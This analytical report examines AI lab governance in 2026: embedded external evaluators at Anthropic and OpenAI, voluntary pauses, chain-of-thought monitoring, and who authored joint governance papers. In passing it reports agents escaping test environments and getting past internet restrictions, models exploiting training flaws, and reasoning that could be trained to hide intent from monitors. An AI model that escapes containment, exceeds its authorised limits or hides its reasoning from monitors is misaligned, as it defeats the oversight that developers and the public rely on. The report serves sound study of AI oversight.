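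### The September 2026 pledges

Eight months later, two labs promised access that could exceed the lowest level. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

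On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Google's signature commits Google DeepMind in general terms to outside assessment, but the September promises of employee-like access came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

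The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both labs sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. To explain a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as valuable intellectual property.

The resulting agreements differ a good deal.

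| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 13 November |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, excluding model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
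| Limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

Anthropic has gone further. METR can publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. The length of the work and the range of information seem close to AAL-2, though it is too early to say whether METR can check the company's most important claims. The ban on seeing model architecture appears to rule out AAL-3, which requires full access to every model.

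Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. It has created three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They will study how OpenAI's models behave during training and inside the company. In 2023, the evaluation paper had recommended testing models in both settings. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. It says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to let it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

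None of this fulfils Altman's original promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

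Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. He noted that the company linked the programme to the White House accord, which is less demanding, and didn't mention what Altman had said on 12 September. He also quoted Apollo Research's terms, which let it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

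Transluce's agreement allows the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues described. Its staff could find that a released model behaves well and an internal one doesn't, but they can publish only the result for the released model. The unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which partly remedies this. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, and it will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

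Employees may be reluctant to help evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought the company had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an employee who read about the dispute would have a reason to be careful about what to tell an evaluator.

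### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR takes no payment for evaluating companies' models, although labs give it free access and computing credits. It can afford this partly because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026, according to METR. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either.

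Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is harder to defend as independent. Anthropic will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since their partnership began in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the lab.

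Goodfire's role at OpenAI is also ambiguous, though in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it looks more like supplementation than confirmation. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This work may make OpenAI's models safer without giving outsiders much evidence about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

### What became of the evaluation paper's advice

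Shevlane and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking developers to invest in research on dangerous-capability tests, write internal policies for using them, support outside researchers and help educate policymakers, though they asked more of developers in the body of the paper.

| Duty | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write policies for testing models and acting on the results | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have safety frameworks | Done |
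| Let outsiders test models and assess risks | Access grew from informal pilots to agreements with evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Partly done |
| Share risk assessments | Anthropic publishes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed | Partly done |
| Test models during training and before use inside the company | OpenAI added an alignment test before wider internal use of its Astra model; outside assessments of training began only in late 2026 | Partly done |
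| Isolate risky models | Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments in 2026 | Not done reliably |
| Delay or pause training after worrying results | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in 2026; Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause | Partly done in practice, reversed as a promise |

The safety frameworks are the evaluation paper's clearest success. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual process in two stages. The company first tests whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is recognisably the evaluation paper's workflow, although the paper did not set the thresholds.

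The companies choose the thresholds in their safety policies and decide what risk is acceptable. In the 2026 auditing paper, Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers, including the three labs, with the four kinds of risk they wanted audits to cover. The policies fully covered information security but only partly covered misuse, unintended behaviour and harms such as emotional dependence. The EU's code of practice fully covered information security, misuse and unintended behaviour.

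The labs seem to have underestimated how much the timing of tests mattered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research stood to gain from this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended earlier testing.

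Company and university researchers had also recommended isolating risky models, but some of the harm in 2026 happened during the tests. The labs may have followed parts of this advice and still failed, because a barrier that contains one model may be too weak for the next.

### Whether the labs would pause

Pausing is the best test of the labs' sincerity, because it costs money and may help a competitor. Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

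As in the earlier game with a careful and a hasty developer, a lab that stops alone loses ground, so Anthropic had a reason to promise caution only when it was far enough ahead. But if every lab followed the same rule, at most one could ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. That would defeat the purpose of the evaluation paper's advice, which based the decision on how dangerous the model was rather than on who was ahead.

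Between July and September, however, both companies did pause some of their work after agents acted outside their tests:

- **OpenAI in August.** It suspended some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.
- **Anthropic in August.** It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
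- **OpenAI in September.** After another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses count in the labs' favour, since no law required them. Anthropic paused some training six months after giving itself more freedom not to, which shows that written promises are a poor guide to behaviour, since labs may do more than they promised as well as less.

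Shevlane and colleagues wanted a worrying test result to stop a training run before anyone was harmed, but in the summer of 2026 the labs mostly paused work after their systems had reached other people's computers. The pauses covered only some kinds of work, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue, without the outside approval that Shevlane and colleagues had envisaged for the future.

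One decision came closer to the paper's advice. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The test results delayed a product that would probably have earned the company money. The decision came soon after the Hugging Face incident, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the same without it.

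### What moved the labs

The dates suggest that incidents and political pressure were the main reasons for the new access. The pledges to embed evaluators came six years after the 2020 report but only about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic cited Amodei's September commitment and the White House accord when it introduced its arrangement with METR. OpenAI also cited the accord, which ITPro took as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act.

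Other industries have a similar history. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the United States began requiring drug makers to get approval before selling new medicines only after a poisonous product killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, because industry leaders supported federal rules in the 1920s. They believed aeroplanes wouldn't reach their commercial potential unless people thought they were safe.

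AI's customers don't yet seem to have had that effect. Brundage and colleagues listed insurers and public buyers among those who could push developers to accept audits, but they proposed stronger incentives because the existing ones were too weak. Law doesn't explain the new access well either, because neither California nor Illinois yet required outside audits of developers.

The joint papers may have mattered more through their authors' later work than through their recommendations. Elizabeth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2020 report, later founded METR. Charlotte Stix, who also co-wrote it, had joined Apollo Research by January 2026. When the labs suddenly needed evaluators, they turned to organisations that people from this group had spent years building. The group might have built these organisations without a joint paper, but the labs could hardly have brought in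 outside evaluators within weeks if nobody had prepared for the job.

The safety frameworks are better evidence of direct influence. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, four months after its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote the evaluation paper. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024. The British government was also asking companies for safety policies at the time, so the paper wasn't the only influence.

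## Whether lab staff stopped signing governance proposals after 2023

Several papers from 2024 to 2026 make it doubtful that company staff had stopped proposing rules for their own employers, although comparing *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) with the four main joint papers might suggest that they had. *Frontier AI Auditing* is about what labs should let outsiders see, but none of its 48 authors listed a lab as an employer. The evaluation paper of May 2023 also called for outside audits, and most of its authors had worked at a lab.

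### Counting the authors

The counts below come from the papers' title pages. An author counts as lab staff if any listed affiliation is OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Lab staff were three of 26 authors on the 2018 report, 15 of 59 on the 2020 report, 13 of 21 on the evaluation paper and six of 24 on the regulation paper.

Some of these figures depend on the counting rule. The six on the regulation paper include Gillian Hadfield, who listed OpenAI last among her four affiliations. Adding the authors from Microsoft and Cohere and the OpenAI contractor would raise the six to nine. The auditing paper's figure would not change, because it had nobody from those companies either.

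### Why five papers can't show a trend

About one in four authors on the 2020 report and the regulation paper worked at a lab. If each of the auditing paper's 48 authors had independently had the same chance of working at one, the probability that none did would be 0.75^48, or about one in a million.

But authors don't decide independently whether to join a paper. The organisers may decide not to invite company staff, or a company may tell all its employees to decline, and either decision affects the whole author list. The auditing paper's 48 authors are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 48.

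The share of authors who are lab staff can also vary widely for reasons unrelated to time. It was 62% on the evaluation paper and 25% on the regulation paper six weeks later, largely because Google DeepMind led the evaluation paper and supplied ten of its authors. If the five papers had come out in random order, the one with the smallest share would have had a one in five chance of coming last.

### A longer series

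Four more papers make the comparison fairer, though they are still only a selection:

- **Computing power.** Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined how governments could use control over AI chips to regulate AI.
- **Online identity.** Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, wrote about tools that would let people show they are real without giving up their privacy.
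- **Monitoring.** Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers watch what their models write while working on a problem.
- **Automated research.** Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked what governments should do if AI systems begin to improve AI very quickly.

The series leaves out *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee letter of July 2026, because it is an open letter.

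| Paper | Date | Lab staff among the authors | Share | Labs listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, on malicious uses | February 2018 | 3 of 26 | 12% | OpenAI 3 |
| Brundage and colleagues, on verifiable claims | April 2020 | 15 of 59 | 25% | OpenAI 10, Google 5 |
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | 13 of 21 | 62% | Google DeepMind 10, OpenAI 2, Anthropic 1 |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | 6 of 24 | 25% | OpenAI 4, Google DeepMind 2 |
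| Sastry and colleagues | February 2024 | 5 of 19 | 26% | OpenAI 5 |
| Adler and colleagues | August 2024 | At least 3 of 32 | At least 9% | OpenAI 3 |
| Korbak and colleagues | July 2025 | 22 of 41 | 54% | Google DeepMind 11, OpenAI 6, Anthropic 5 |
| Brundage and colleagues, on auditing | January 2026 | 0 of 48 | 0% | None |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | 3 of 22 | 14% | Anthropic 2, OpenAI 1 |

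Lab staff account for 37 of the 130 names (28%) on the four papers up to 2023 and at least 33 of the 162 names (20%) on the five later papers. Without the 2025 paper on monitoring, the later share falls to 9%, so the size of the decline depends mostly on whether that paper counts as a governance proposal.

### The papers of 2024

The paper on computing power is clearly a governance proposal. Sastry and colleagues argued, as the 2020 report had, that hardware is easier to control than code or data, partly because large data centres are hard to hide and a few companies dominate the most important steps in making chips. They described 12 possible measures. For example, developers and cloud companies might have to report how much computing power they used for training, and countries might keep an international register of AI chips. Under one of the strictest measures, a risky training run could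 go ahead only if several parties approved it.

Three of the paper's eight primary authors worked at OpenAI, including Girish Sastry, the first author. But the group discussed these measures "without prescribing specific policies", and its members disagreed considerably over which, if any, would be desirable. They also warned that controls on computing power could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

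Two OpenAI researchers, Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig, are listed first on the personhood credentials paper. Its subject is much further from what a lab must do before training or releasing a model.

### The 2025 paper on reading models' reasoning

Before it answers, a reasoning model works through the problem in writing, called its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues recommended using an automated monitor to read the chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models that exploit flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought.

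The method should work best on difficult tasks. In the usual language model design, information passes through a series of layers and can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only if the model writes it down. A long enough line of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text. Models also tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but this is less dependable because they could do some of it without writing anything.

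Developers could easily lose this source of information. If they reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write harmless text that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. Some experimental designs let a model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words.

Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure how well people or software can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning became harder to monitor during training, a developer might go back to an earlier saved copy. It could also accept some loss of monitoring ability if the change that caused it made the model much better behaved. They took no position on whether companies should show users the chain of thought. Users could report problems, but companies might then train models to write reasoning that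 looks safe, to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity.

These recommendations don't involve laws, regulators or penalties. The 2020 report didn't propose binding duties either, so this alone isn't a good reason to leave the 2025 paper out of the series. But most of the 2020 mechanisms were meant to help outsiders check a developer's claims, whereas under the 2025 recommendations the developer would largely measure its own models and decide how to respond to the results. A lab that gave up a more efficient design to keep its model's reasoning readable would also have no assurance that its competitors would do the same. The paper strongly suggests that staff of rival labs could still write together, but it is weak evidence that they were still willing to propose rules for their employers.

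### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues went much further. They define an intelligence explosion as AI systems doing so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress take months or less. Olson (2026) reported on the paper for Axios on 28 September in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

The lab staff who signed it include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Anton Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also signed but isn't in the count. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

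The argument rests on a feedback loop. Better AI systems can do more AI research, which produces better systems. Working against this, new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues compared the two effects with a formula that economists use to study innovation, in which A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research work:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

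Here λ measures how much extra research work helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The authors assume that E grows in proportion to A if AI does all the research. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gave 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality takes 0.5^0.39, or about 76%, as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine of them take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

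This result is fragile because progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1, and for two of the three research areas the range of plausible values extends well below that, in one case to 0.38. The calculation also assumes that computing power and data never run short. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that an intelligence explosion of this kind may be impossible if researchers need ever larger experiments to find improvements.

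Companies have much of the information researchers would need to improve the estimate, such as how labs divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. The paper already relies on figures that companies chose to publish. Anthropic, for example, reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues described such voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven. They thought existing laws in California, New York and the EU either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

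They urged policymakers to consider several requirements:

- Companies would report to governments and outside auditors on how much of their AI research they had automated, how fast their systems were improving and what had gone wrong.
- Independent bodies would evaluate AI systems before a company used them internally, or work inside the company as auditors or supervisors. The authors compared this with the regulation of American nuclear plants and banks.
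- Companies would have to meet certain conditions to continue developing or using these systems. The conditions could include a limit on how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period.
- Some systems would run only in isolated environments, and governments would prepare ways to pause particular research work in data centres.

These measures are at least as demanding as the licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. The regulation paper had already mentioned one limit on capability growth, avoiding large jumps between generations of models, as a possible safety standard. Both groups were cautious about details. Chan and colleagues mostly wrote that policymakers "should consider" a measure, and warned that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

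The papers on regulation and on computing power had warned that controls on AI could concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warned that an intelligence explosion could also concentrate it. One of their three main risks was the erosion of checks on power, including checks within and between companies.

Clark and Pachocki took less of a risk by signing than they would have a year earlier. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, and three days later both their employers promised to let evaluators in. But a legal limit on how fast their models could improve would burden the companies far more than hosting a few evaluators.

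### Why familiar names left the labs

Many of the people who had written joint papers at labs kept writing them after they left. Of the auditing paper's 48 authors, Brundage, Sastry, Adler and Cullen O'Keefe had signed earlier papers in the series as OpenAI staff. Scott Emmons had listed Google DeepMind as his affiliation on the monitoring paper six months before. An affiliation may reveal little about a person's interests. Sastry, for example, signed as an OpenAI employee in 2020 and 2024, as an independent researcher in January 2026, and from an organisation called Guidelight that September.

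OpenAI lost almost everyone who had done this work in 2023. Five people listed OpenAI as an affiliation on that year's two papers: Brundage, Hadfield, O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo. By January 2026 all five had other affiliations. Korinek, a corresponding author of the regulation paper, had no lab among his employers when it was written but had added Anthropic by 2026.

Brundage gave limits on publication as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024. But OpenAI staff had helped write two governance papers that year, one of them with Brundage, so the company was still allowing some of this work. Six OpenAI employees signed the monitoring paper after he left. The limits may have stopped other proposals that were less welcome to the company, and outsiders would never have seen those proposals.

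Moves into government explain less. Leung joined the British government, and by 2025 Jasmine Wang, who had worked on the 2020 report partly while at OpenAI, was at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the others went elsewhere. Government employees can also still sign papers, as six of the monitoring paper's authors did while at the institute.

Lobbying may have mattered more. Once a legislature is considering a bill, the bill's supporters can quote an employee's recommendation against the employer's lobbyists. In August 2024, the month OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, its staff published on online identity, which had little to do with the bill. Pachocki signed a paper on regulation only after OpenAI had publicly asked for rules. This timing fits the explanation well, but the timing of a few papers is weak evidence. Biden's executive order had also introduced reporting requirements for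 developers months before OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper on computing power.

Auditors' need for independence is the most convincing explanation for the lack of lab staff among the auditing paper's signatories. Six of its authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which agreed later that year to evaluate a lab from the inside, and readers might distrust auditing standards that the audited companies had helped write. But this can't explain the wider pattern, because researchers from METR and Apollo Research had co-written the monitoring paper with 22 lab employees, and a lab had led the 2023 paper that called for external audits.

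Company staff continued to sign governance papers after 2023. OpenAI employees were still writing about regulation in 2024, the large cross-company paper of 2025 covered a more technical subject and proposed only voluntary measures, and a few senior people returned to binding rules in 2026. Google DeepMind came closest to withdrawing. Its staff helped write both 2023 papers and were the largest group of authors on the monitoring paper, but none signed the papers on computing power, auditing or an intelligence explosion. Lab staff also seem to have less control over the text than they did. Leung and O'Keefe did much of the work on the 2023 regulation paper while at OpenAI, whereas the 2026 paper's first and last authors, Alan Chan and Sören Mindermann, work at GovAI and Cambridge.
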